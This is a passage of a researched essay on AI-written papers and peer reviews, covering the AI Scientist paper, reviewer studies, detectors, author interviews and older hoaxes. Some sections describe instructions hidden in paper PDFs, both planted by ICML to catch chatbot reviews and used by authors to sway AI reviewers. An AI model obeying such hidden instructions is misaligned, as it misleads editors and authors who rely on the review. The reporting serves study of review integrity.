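Yamada and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves, as if for the main conference, and examined the code. They also summarise the workshop reviewers' criticisms of all three papers. Two of the three reviewers let the team print their reviews of the successful paper. The table compares the team's criticisms with the workshop reviewers'.

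| Fault that the team found | Whether the workshop reviewers raised it |
|---|---|
| About 57% overlap between training and test data | No |
| A caption that misinterprets the results in its figure | No |
| A figure that contradicts a claim in the paper | No |
| An unclear account of what the method does | No, and one reviewer seems to have misunderstood it |
| A perfect score that mainly reflected an easy task | No |
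| A textbook cited in place of the inventors of a standard method | No |
| Tests only on simple, artificial data | Yes |

The overlap is the most serious fault. A test of whether a network can handle new problems has to use problems it hasn't seen. If 57% of the test items also appeared in training, the paper could have reported a negative result even if its method brought a real improvement. Suppose the network got 95% of the familiar items right with or without the method, and the method raised its accuracy on unfamiliar items from 60% to 70%. Its overall accuracy would rise only from about 80% to 84%, and a researcher might reasonably conclude that the method did little.

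The team found the overlap by examining the code, so it would be unfair to blame the reviewers for missing it. The faulty caption and the contradictory figure are better tests of whether reviewers catch errors, because the evidence was in the paper. The contradictory figure showed that a network with an "attention" mechanism, which lets it focus on the relevant parts of its input, clearly outperformed the basic network, contrary to the paper's claim. However, this was the paper's fifth figure, and the system had instructions to put at most four in the main text, so it was probably in the appendix, which reviewers may have skipped.

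One of the printed reviews suggests testing a network with attention but doesn't mention that figure. The reviewer meant a transformer, which is a different kind of network, but the figure was still relevant to the question.

The same reviewer also seems to have misunderstood the method. The basic network in the paper reads a sequence one item at a time, turning each item into a list of numbers and updating a running memory of what it has read. The method discouraged sudden changes in the numbers for the items, but the paper's wording could make readers think the method applied to the memory. The team warned that readers might make this mistake, and the reviewer made it in their summary. This reviewer gave the paper a 7 and said they were confident in their assessment.

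In the other printed review, the reviewer was less confident. They recommended acceptance with a 6 but ticked a confidence level meaning that they quite likely had not understood central parts of the paper. This honesty would have helped organisers decide how much weight to give the score.

All three reviewers asked for a better explanation of why the method should work, objected to conclusions about neural networks in general drawn from tests on one kind, and wanted more varied tasks. These criticisms are sensible, but most concern what was missing from the paper, and a reviewer can make them after reading the description of the experiments. To catch the faults they missed, the reviewers would have had to compare the text with the figures, or the paper with its code.

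This is only one paper, so it doesn't support a general conclusion about reviewers. The team also knew that a machine had written it, had the code, and held it to a higher standard than the workshop did. Nobody examined the workshop's human-written papers in the same way, so the reviewers may have missed as many faults in those. As with the letters to legislators, only a comparison with human writing could show whether AI authorship made any difference.

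Even after finding the faults, the team considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop. That seems generous given the overlap, and the team had an obvious interest in judging the paper favourably. But it shows that a reviewer can notice the errors and still give a favourable score, so the written reviews are much better evidence here than the scores of what the reviewers missed.

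The reviewers may also have distinguished better papers from worse ones reasonably well. According to the technical report, the team thought that only one of its three papers was good enough for the workshop, and it was the one the reviewers favoured. Chance alone would produce that agreement a third of the time. Sakana AI's earlier announcement suggested that all three papers might qualify, so the reviewers' scores may have influenced the team's stricter verdict.

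### The automated reviewer

Lu and colleagues also built an AI reviewer and used it to argue that the system's papers improve as the underlying models do. They tested the reviewer on past ICLR submissions. On papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, it had a balanced accuracy of 66%. This is the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would score 50%. Human reviewers in an experiment at another conference agreed with each other to about the same extent.

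The average combines two quite different success rates. The automated reviewer accepted 83% of the papers the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those it had rejected. It also reads only the finished PDF, so it could not have found overlapping data in the code. The rising scores show that newer models write papers that look better to this fairly lenient reviewer. The research behind them has probably improved too, but someone would have to check the experiments to confirm it.

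### Accepted papers with more human help

Other companies have reported accepted AI papers, with more human involvement. Sakana AI describes papers that another group, apparently the Autoscience Institute, sent to a track for very short papers at ICLR 2025. People wrote the related work section, polished the language, and corrected the citations and formatting. On average, the reviewers recommended rejection, but the papers were accepted because the track is meant to be inclusive. Sakana AI is a competitor with a rival claim to be first, though its account cites the group's own report.

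Zochi, an AI system built by the company Intology, produced a paper that passed peer review for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Scientific American reports that human researchers helped, including by verifying the results before submission and corresponding with the reviewers.

People verified the results in Zochi's paper and answered its reviewers' questions, both of which matter more than polishing sentences would. Verification could have caught the overlapping data in the AI Scientist's paper. Reviewers at a main conference may change their scores after reading the authors' answers, so the reviewers of Zochi's paper were partly assessing people who understood it. Zochi's success is better evidence than the AI Scientist's that AI can contribute to publishable research, because its paper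 had to meet a higher standard. But it is weaker evidence that reviewers can't catch a machine's mistakes, because people had already looked for them.

### AI papers that nobody announced

Most AI-written papers reach conferences without an agreement to withdraw them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 2026, it required authors in that track to write their papers substantially themselves and use AI only for tasks such as copy-editing. NeurIPS (2026) explains that AI-generated text is "often slick" but can differ significantly from what the authors meant.

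Many people seem to have ignored the rule. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports that the detector Pangram gave 273 of the 971 submissions a score of 100% AI. The exact share is uncertain because the result depends on how the detector divides up the text. With one setting, 42.7% of papers scored at least 90%, but with a medium-sized detection window, only 12.7% did. An organiser who rejected every paper scoring at least 90% could therefore reject more than three times as many by changing this setting.

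Invented references are easier to establish, and they are real errors. The same article describes a Columbia University study of biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive. The share containing at least one made-up reference rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026. The authors or reviewers could have discovered the problem by trying to look up these references, but apparently they didn't.

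This is stronger evidence that reviewers miss errors than anything in the AI Scientist experiment, because it involves many papers and the faults are easy to verify. Reviewers probably missed them through lack of effort more than lack of ability, since looking up a reference takes no special skill. The study can't show how often reviewers catch invented references, though, because the papers in which they caught them were corrected or never published.

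The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, now penalizes this kind of carelessness. Thomas Dietterich, who heads its computer science section, announced in May 2026 that if a paper contained clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or leftover remarks from a chatbot, every author would be banned for a year. After the ban, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted. This seems a better rule than a limit on a detector's score, because authors can check for such evidence themselves and an accuser can prove it is there.

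### Asking the authors

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has begun, with good reason, to question the people who submit papers. Its submissions tripled in a year, according to 机器之心, and single-author submissions rose thirteenfold. The share of submissions that its editors rejected without sending them to reviewers rose from about 6% in 2023 to about 53% by 2026.

In a September 2026 post on TMLR's blog, Nihar Shah, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, described his interviews with authors. During two weeks in August, he informally picked ten papers that were due for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk to him first. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one made an appointment but didn't turn up. Shah met the other seven, who included students, university teachers and independent researchers.

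He asked basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed, what a symbol meant and where the text supported a claim in the abstract. He also asked about technical details and experimental design.

| How the authors did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered everything | 1 |
| Explained the main ideas but struggled with the details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

The three papers in the bottom row each had a single author, so none of the gaps in understanding could be attributed to an absent co-author. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing of what they had submitted. The third couldn't find support in the paper for several of the main results in its abstract. After the meetings, authors who had failed the basic questions on two papers sent Shah written answers, and Pangram rated both sets as 100% AI. In another interview, an author explaining a method of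 analysis unintentionally described p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one produces a significant result.

Shah rejected all ten papers and invited only the author who had answered everything to resubmit. He had found a major error in one of that paper's main conclusions, which the author then acknowledged. The interview had correctly identified someone who understood the work, but it took an expert reading the paper to find the error. Shah used a language model to help him follow the papers, some of which involved ideas new to him.

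The interviews don't show how common such authors are among TMLR's submissions, let alone among the papers it publishes. Shah chose only papers that editors already meant to reject, and he knew this when he questioned the authors. He also had no comparison group of people who had written good papers, some of whom might have stumbled over a detail in a live conversation. But it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for a sole author who doesn't know what the paper is about.

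They also took Shah 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, or about three hours each. A journal run by volunteers can't spend that long on every submission.

### An automatic exam on one's own paper

Shah and three colleagues have therefore developed an automatic version, described in *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes an exam for each paper, which authors take under supervision. The questions ask them to pick out the correct version of a claim, justify a choice or define a concept that the paper doesn't explain, and say when its method or main finding would fail.

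In a trial of the exam, 31 researchers each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar paper, with 15 minutes for each set. The scores separated researchers' own papers from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.90. They did not do significantly better on unfamiliar papers from their own field than on those from other fields, which suggests the exam tests more than general expertise.

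机器之心 also reports that the multiple-choice questions were nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.595, because people could search the PDF for the answer. Without those questions, the AUC rose to 0.934. One participant asked an AI to explain the unfamiliar paper from beginning to end before the exam, but still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper.

That last result is encouraging but comes from one person. The trial compared authors with people who had no stake in the unfamiliar paper. Someone who wants to publish an AI-written paper could study it for a week, with the AI's help, and might do much better. Payan and colleagues would see some benefit in this, since they hope the exam will encourage authors to study their work. They are testing what they call the "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning needed to assess a paper critically. They stress that an author can have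 this capacity without having checked anything, and that the paper can still be wrong.

The exam also fails some genuine authors. According to 机器之心, it would misjudge about one in five of them even at its best. Several participants complained about rigid grading. One was told that an answer about the paper's method was wrong, and objected that they had designed the method themselves. Others pointed out that a co-author may have handled the part in question, or that the exam could penalise slow typists and people who write English less fluently.

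Whether this error rate is tolerable depends on who takes the exam. Suppose it fails 80% of authors who don't understand their papers and 20% of those who do. If one author in ten doesn't understand the paper, about 70% of those who fail will be authors who do. If the share is three in seven, as in Shah's interviews, only about 25% of those who fail will be authors who understand their papers. The exam therefore makes much more sense for papers that an editor already doubts than for every submission.

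TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 editors will ask some authors to take the automated interview before their papers can go to full review. Payan and colleagues warn against treating a failed answer as proof that an author broke the rules, and most of their participants wanted human oversight and a way to appeal.

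## AI-written peer reviews read as human reviews

Some reviewers have a chatbot write their reviews. Editors use these reviews to decide whether to publish a paper, and authors use them to revise it, often believing that a colleague wrote them. Unlike an exam script, a review can be useful whoever wrote it, because an author can benefit from any correct criticism. An unnoticed AI-written review therefore does harm mainly if it is worse than a person's would have been, or if several reviews that look independent come from the same model.

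### How many reviews AI writes

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, estimate that AI wrote about 20% of ICLR's reviews in 2025 and 12% of those at the journal *Nature Communications*. For each venue, they trained a detector on human reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, and an equal number they generated with a DeepSeek model. They then ran the detector on samples of reviews from later years.

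| Year | ICLR reviews classed as AI-written | *Nature Communications* reviews classed as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 of 1,937 (0.1%) | 0 of 348 |
| 2023 | 0 of 1,887 | 1 of 287 (0.3%) |
| 2024 | 133 of 1,818 (7.3%) | 8 of 460 (1.7%) |
| 2025 | 392 of 1,961 (20.0%) | 50 of 406 (12.3%) |

The top two rows are a good check on false alarms, since few reviewers can have used a chatbot that early. Two hits in 3,824 ICLR reviews suggest a false alarm rate of around 0.05%, which is too low to explain the rise. Sampling error is also small, about two percentage points either way for ICLR in 2025 and three for the journal.

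The main uncertainty is what share of AI-written reviews the detector catches. It was trained on one model's reviews, all written from one kind of prompt, and may miss reviews by ChatGPT or reviews that a person drafted and a chatbot polished. Shen and Wang think their figures probably understate AI use, and other estimates support them. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, cite a study that found AI assistance in at least 15.8% of ICLR's 2024 reviews, about twice Shen and Wang's figure for that year. That study also found that AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores, and that borderline papers with such a review were more likely to be accepted. Pangram estimated that about 21% of reviews in an ICLR round were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some sign of AI use.

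Outside computer science, nearly 40% of reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* now contain some AI-generated text, according to the newsletter Scalene. The journal's AI task force reports in *More Versus Better* (2026) that AI-generated writing in reviews is lower in quality and covers a narrower range of topics than human writing.

Some of this use was within the rules, because ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models in 2026 if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. Detectors don't show whether a reviewer disclosed the use, so these figures are only an upper limit on how many of the detected reviews involved undisclosed AI use.

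*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examines 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that submitting authors had accused of being AI-generated. Pangram classed 86.2% of them as fully AI-generated and only 3.4% as fully human. If Pangram is right, most of the accusations were too, though some authors may have checked the reviews with Pangram before accusing anyone. The accusations were also rare. The paper counts 8,015 submissions with at least one AI review and one human review, so even if all 58 accusations were right, they would cover less than 1% of the AI reviews, unless authors made many more that the researchers didn't collect. Authors have a good reason to keep quiet, since an accusation might annoy the people deciding on their paper.

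### How ICML caught reviewers who broke its rules

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to identify AI reviews without anyone having to recognise the prose. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method on behalf of the organisers, who included Nihar Shah, the editor who interviewed TMLR's authors. Reviewers followed either a strict policy that banned language models completely or a permissive one that allowed them for understanding the paper and polishing the review. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one.

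In the PDF of every paper, the organisers hid an instruction to include two specific phrases in the review. A language model would read the instruction, but a person normally wouldn't see it. The organisers picked each paper's phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would usually include both phrases without knowing it. A person then checked each review that contained both phrases, in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was reporting it.

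This caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, and the conference rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the strict policy. A detector that relies on writing style could not justify punishments on this scale, because a false alarm rate of even 1% across tens of thousands of reviews would wrongly flag hundreds of them.

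The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but this can't be compared with the 20% at ICLR because ICML counted only reviews by people under the strict policy, and caught only the careless ones. Anyone who rewrote the chatbot's text or removed the hidden instruction would have escaped detection, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Some models also ignored the instruction, although most followed it over 80% of the time in tests.

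Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews. ICML therefore has close to perfect evidence of where 795 reviews came from, but none of their quality. Deleting them all was fair to people who kept their promise, but some of the deleted reviews may have been better than their replacements.

NeurIPS used a similar trap later in 2026, but it caused more problems. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the trap's telltale phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found a hidden prompt when he converted a PDF to Word, assumed the authors had planted it to get a better review, and at first rejected their paper. He withdrew the objection after finding a prompt in a second paper. Shah defends the approach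 and says researchers overwhelmingly supported ICML's version.

### Which reviews editors prefer

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) is the most ambitious blind comparison so far. It used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. These reviews were unusually good, with 65 of the 74 authors who answered a survey rating theirs high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

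Another AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did most of the judging. It saw each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the human review won none. In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order.

To test whether the AI judge simply favored AI prose, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage. They also kept it among reviews of similar length. Style is unlikely to explain the whole result, but two language models may still have similar criteria for good criticism.

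The evidence from human readers is much more limited. Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten pairs of reviews, without knowing that one review in every pair was AI-written, and judged the AI review better in 26 of the 30 comparisons. If the judgments were independent, the true preference rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%, and the range is wider if all three editors read the same ten pairs, as Dolan's account suggests. The editors weren't asked who wrote each review, so the result measures preference and doesn't give a detection rate.

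The editors had not read the manuscripts, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). This is a serious limitation, because the test measures only how useful a review looks. Someone who reads only the review can see that it is clear, detailed and constructive, but can't tell whether a statistical correction it describes as missing is actually on page 12. The test is still realistic, since a journal editor skimming reviews of a paper outside their field is in a similar position.

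King and Worthington have two answers to this. When they gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. They also audited individual claims and found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%), compared with 152 in 956 for the human reviewers (15.9%). The audit counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. That makes it a good test of whether a reviewer read the paper correctly, but bad scientific advice could pass if the manuscript didn't contradict it.

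Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, lists other criticisms: nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model drew up the categories for comparing reviews, and the editors were probably not experts in the papers' subjects. The objection about expertise affects the overall preference for the same reason that the unread manuscripts do, but the one about categories doesn't. Erz still believes language models review papers very well and uses them on his own drafts.

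King and Worthington also cite two smaller comparisons, with different results. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were which. They scored the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher on five of seven criteria. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Both results could be true, since a review can score well on most criteria and still contain much the same points as other reviews.

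### What 45 scientists thought of the criticisms

Judging whether a criticism is correct requires someone who knows the field and has read the paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 such scientists, who spent 469 hours on reviews of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those rated above 0.

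The human reviews were those the journals had published. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the AI reviews. They had access to the papers' supplementary files and code, and could make at most five criticisms each. For every paper, the scientist also picked the best and worst human reviewer.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Full marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
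| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. On the combined measure in the last column, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human, and the other two models' scores were not significantly different from the best human's.

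Kim and colleagues regard the five-criticism limit as a stricter standard for the AI, but it probably raised the AI's averages. A model limited to five criticisms will choose its most important ones, while a conscientious person also lists typos and unclear labels, which lower the average. The best human reviewers received full marks for 544 criticisms and GPT-5.2 for 259, so an author would have got about twice as many good criticisms from the best human, along with more trivial ones.

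The scientists' overall verdicts were also less one-sided than the Harvard result. They thought GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best human review on 48.6% of papers, and Claude's and Gemini's did on about 30%. The Harvard study used a newer model, which may explain some of the difference. The human standard also differed, since Kim and colleagues compared each AI review with the best of up to three human ones. But the two studies differ even on whether human or AI reviewers make more mistakes, and I suspect the judges largely explain why.

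GPT-5.5 and the editors could tell whether a review looked rigorous, while Kim and colleagues' scientists knew what was normal in the field. One AI review complained that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A scientist replied that CERN, the laboratory, keeps this material internal and that nobody expects authors to release it. The complaint would sound excellent to an editor from another field, and nothing in the manuscript contradicts it.

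The scientists' 260 comments described 16 kinds of weakness. The most common was ignorance of such norms, with 54 comments, and another 46 concerned excessive or irrelevant demands. In 37 cases the AI said that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a study of future air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction over several lines, with an equation. Kim and colleagues say this happens because an AI reviewer that has read too many files to hold in memory summarises them and loses details.

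The AI reviewers did better at tedious work. The scientists often praised them for checking statistics and reading code, and one admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long. The AI Scientist's makers found the overlapping data in its workshop paper only when they examined the code, so a similar AI reviewer might have caught the overlap that three people missed.

These ratings have weaknesses. The scientists knew which reviews were AI-written, and the admissions officers' ratings suggest that knowing this can lower a score. The scientists also often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, but because they considered most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. All 82 papers eventually appeared in *Nature* or one of its sister journals, so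 the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a hopeless paper.

### Labelled AI reviews at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AI reviewing at AAAI, another large AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review for the 2026 conference received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance, then criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

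Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses rating human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored better than the human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They scored worse on the other three, which were overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

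The survey was voluntary, and only about 2,000 of the responses concerned AI reviews. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because the AI never recommended rejecting their papers. Biswas and colleagues also didn't check whether the errors respondents said the AI had found were real. Still, people rated the reviews highly even though they were labeled as AI-written, which weakens the case for hiding that an AI wrote them.

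Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

### Papers that fool AI reviewers

The authors in these studies had mostly written for human readers, but authors who expect an AI reviewer can write for it. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that such tools have serious problems. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes controlled studies in which AI reviewers' judgments shifted although the scientific evidence in the paper had not improved. Some authors hide instructions to the reviewer in the text, while others revise the wording repeatedly until the AI approves.

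Wang and colleagues point out that a higher score for the same science doesn't prove manipulation, because clearer writing can deserve a better review. Good presentation also misleads people. But an author can easily test fifty versions of a paper on a chatbot, which isn't possible with a human reviewer. High marks for honest authors' papers are therefore weak evidence of how an AI reviewer would handle a bad paper that somebody had polished for it.

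### When reviewers share a blind spot

Journals ask for several reviews partly because one reviewer may notice what another misses. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, that rises to 50%, and an editor learns no more from three favourable reviews than from one.

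Kim and colleagues measured how alike the reviewers were by pairing every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. They counted a pair as overlapping if both criticisms were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The overlap was 21.0% between AI reviewers and 3.1% between human reviewers. Elsewhere, their paper gives these figures as 20.9% and 3.4%.

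This almost sevenfold difference exaggerates how much more alike the AI reviewers are, because the measure depends on the length of the reviews. Two people who make nine criticisms each produce 81 pairs. If they share three criticisms, the overlap is 3 in 81, or 3.7%. Two AI reviewers who make four criticisms each produce only 16 pairs, so sharing three gives an overlap of 19%. The AI reviewers in this example share three quarters of their criticisms and the people share a third, so the AI reviewers are still more alike, but only a little over twice as alike. People asked for only their five most important criticisms might also overlap more.

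The human figure is fragile for another reason. There were 65,704 pairs, too many to check by hand, so GPT-5.4 classified them and the researchers corrected for its mistakes with the formula

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of real overlaps (its sensitivity) and correctly classified 96.8% of non-overlapping pairs (its specificity). These values imply that it reported an overlap in about 6% of the human pairs, and that roughly half of those reports were false. If its specificity were really 95.8%, the estimated human overlap would fall from 3.4% to 2.2%, while the AI overlap would barely change.

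Shared blind spots are better measured by how much a second and third AI reviewer add. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, and three together raised 46.3%. Three independent reviewers who each raised 26.9% would together have raised 61% (1 − 0.731³). Two would have raised 47%, about as many as the three AI reviewers did. Three human reviewers probably wouldn't be fully independent either, since some faults are obvious to everyone and others to hardly anyone.

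The three AI reviewers also came from three different companies. Secret AI reviews of the same paper may all come from one popular chatbot, and could be even more alike. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports 1,850 ICLR 2026 submissions with at least two AI reviews and at least two human ones, so it isn't rare for a paper to get more than one AI review.

That paper also compares how well the two kinds of review predicted the conference's decisions. Among submissions with at least one of each, an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one 82% of the time for human reviews and 71% of the time for AI reviews. The gap was smaller, 80% against 75%, for submissions with at least two of each. The paper attributes the difference to AI reviewers' uniformity. Or the committee members who made the decisions may have recognised some AI reviews and quietly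 given them less weight, as the admissions officers seem to have done with essays.

A single AI review is much less of a problem. Its overlap with a human review was 5.1%, about the same as between two human reviews. Liang, Zhang and colleagues had earlier found much the same for GPT-4. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. One labelled AI review per paper, as at AAAI, therefore adds new criticisms, and the editor knows to count it once. If AI reviews are secret, an editor may see two reviewers raise the same mistaken objection and take their agreement as confirmation.

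## Hoax papers and planted errors before language models

Editors and reviewers accepted nonsense and missed serious errors long before language models could write papers. Their record with human-written papers is a comparison that most tests with AI papers lack. Hoaxes mainly show whether anybody read the paper. Experiments that planted errors in papers, or sent the same paper to two committees, show more about how well reviewers judge what they read.

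### Sokal and SCIgen

Late in 1994, Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, sent the cultural studies journal *Social Text* an article that drew philosophical and political conclusions from modern physics. He had filled it with nonsense. The journal published it in 1996, and Sokal then revealed the hoax in the magazine *Lingua Franca*. According to *Sokal's Hoax* (1996), Sokal believed the editors had accepted the article because it sounded good and flattered their ideology.

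The editors did not consult a physicist, according to Southern Methodist University's page *Alan Sokal's Postmodern Hoax*, so the hoax did not test whether an expert reviewer would have caught the errors. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal wrote that an apparent decline in intellectual rigour in parts of the American humanities had troubled him for years. But one acceptance can't show a decline, or even that such journals usually accept nonsense. After one success in one attempt, the true acceptance rate could, with 95% confidence, be as low as 5%.

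SCIgen produced nonsense in much larger quantities. Three graduate students at MIT wrote the program in 2005 to test publishers' quality control, according to Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (2014). The program randomly generates computer science papers that are grammatical but meaningless, complete with figures and citations.

Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, later found computer-generated papers in more than 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers* (2014) reports that the publishers Springer and IEEE began removing over 120 of them. In January 2013, one of Springer's own journals had published an article by Labbé on detecting SCIgen papers. Springer said in a statement, included in Retraction Watch's *Unfortunately, scientific publishing is not immune to fraud and mistakes*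 (2014), that it was warned about its 16 fake papers in February 2014.

Nobody knows how many SCIgen papers conferences rejected, so these cases don't give an acceptance rate. Freethought Blogs' *Gibberish papers discovered and withdrawn* (2014) also objects that conference proceedings vary widely in how much review they get, and usually get less than journals. Springer said these proceedings were supposed to have been peer reviewed, but it is hard to believe that a computer scientist read the papers carefully. A reader could have rejected them without recognising that a machine wrote them, since they would have been just as worthless if a person had written them.

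### Bohannon's 304 journals

The journalist John Bohannon ran a more systematic test in 2013, which he described in his Science article *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*. He wrote a paper claiming that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells, then wrote a program to make hundreds of versions with different chemicals, lichens and cell types. He sent one version to each of 304 open-access journals, which were free to read and charged authors a fee on publication. The fee gave the journals a reason to accept bad papers.

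The paper had errors that any competent reviewer should have noticed. According to one graph's caption, larger doses had a larger effect, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells also received alcohol, which is toxic to cells, while the comparison cells did not. In a second experiment, meant to test whether the chemical made radiation more effective, the comparison cells received no radiation.

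By the time Bohannon's article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be defunct. His totals imply roughly this breakdown, assuming that every journal whose reviewers noticed a scientific problem had reached a decision:

| What the journal did | Journals | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the paper and noticed a scientific problem | 36 | 16 (44%) |
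| Reviewed it without noticing one | 70 | 58 (83%) |
| Showed no sign of review | 149 | 83 (56%) |
| All decisions | 255 | 157 (62%) |

Journals that visibly reviewed the paper accepted it more often than those that didn't. This may be because editors could reject the paper without review if they saw at a glance that it was hopeless. Most of the reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. The top row matters most for interpreting tests with AI papers, because it counts the 16 journals that accepted the paper after a reviewer had pointed out its faults.

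The main objection is that Bohannon had no comparison group of subscription journals, so he could not show that open-access journals were worse. In comments under The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open access sting reveals deception missed opportunities* (2013), a critic quotes his explanation for leaving them out, which was that traditional journals take months, sometimes more than a year, to decide. Critics also objected to his sample because nearly half of the publishers were on a blacklist of suspected predatory publishers. Of the blacklisted publishers that reached a decision, 82% accepted the paper, compared with 45% of publishers in a respectable directory of open-access journals.

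Another commenter there, apparently from the journal index Web of Science, reported that the index covered only three of the 157 journals that had accepted the paper, but 36 of the 98 that had rejected it. So 36 of the 39 indexed journals, or 92%, made the right decision. Bohannon's test is good evidence that many journals did little or no real review, but his 62% acceptance rate should not be applied to journals in general.

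### Papers with known errors

Planting errors in a realistic paper and sending it to a reputable journal's reviewers is a better test of the reviewers themselves. Godlee and colleagues (1998), writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Smith (1997) reports in a BMJ editorial, *Peer review*, that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none.

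Neither knowing the authors' names nor having to sign their reports affected how many errors reviewers found. One group did not know they were in a study, and their performance did not differ from the others' by a statistically significant amount. That group's reviews were a covert test of error detection, which hardly any of the experiments with AI text have included.

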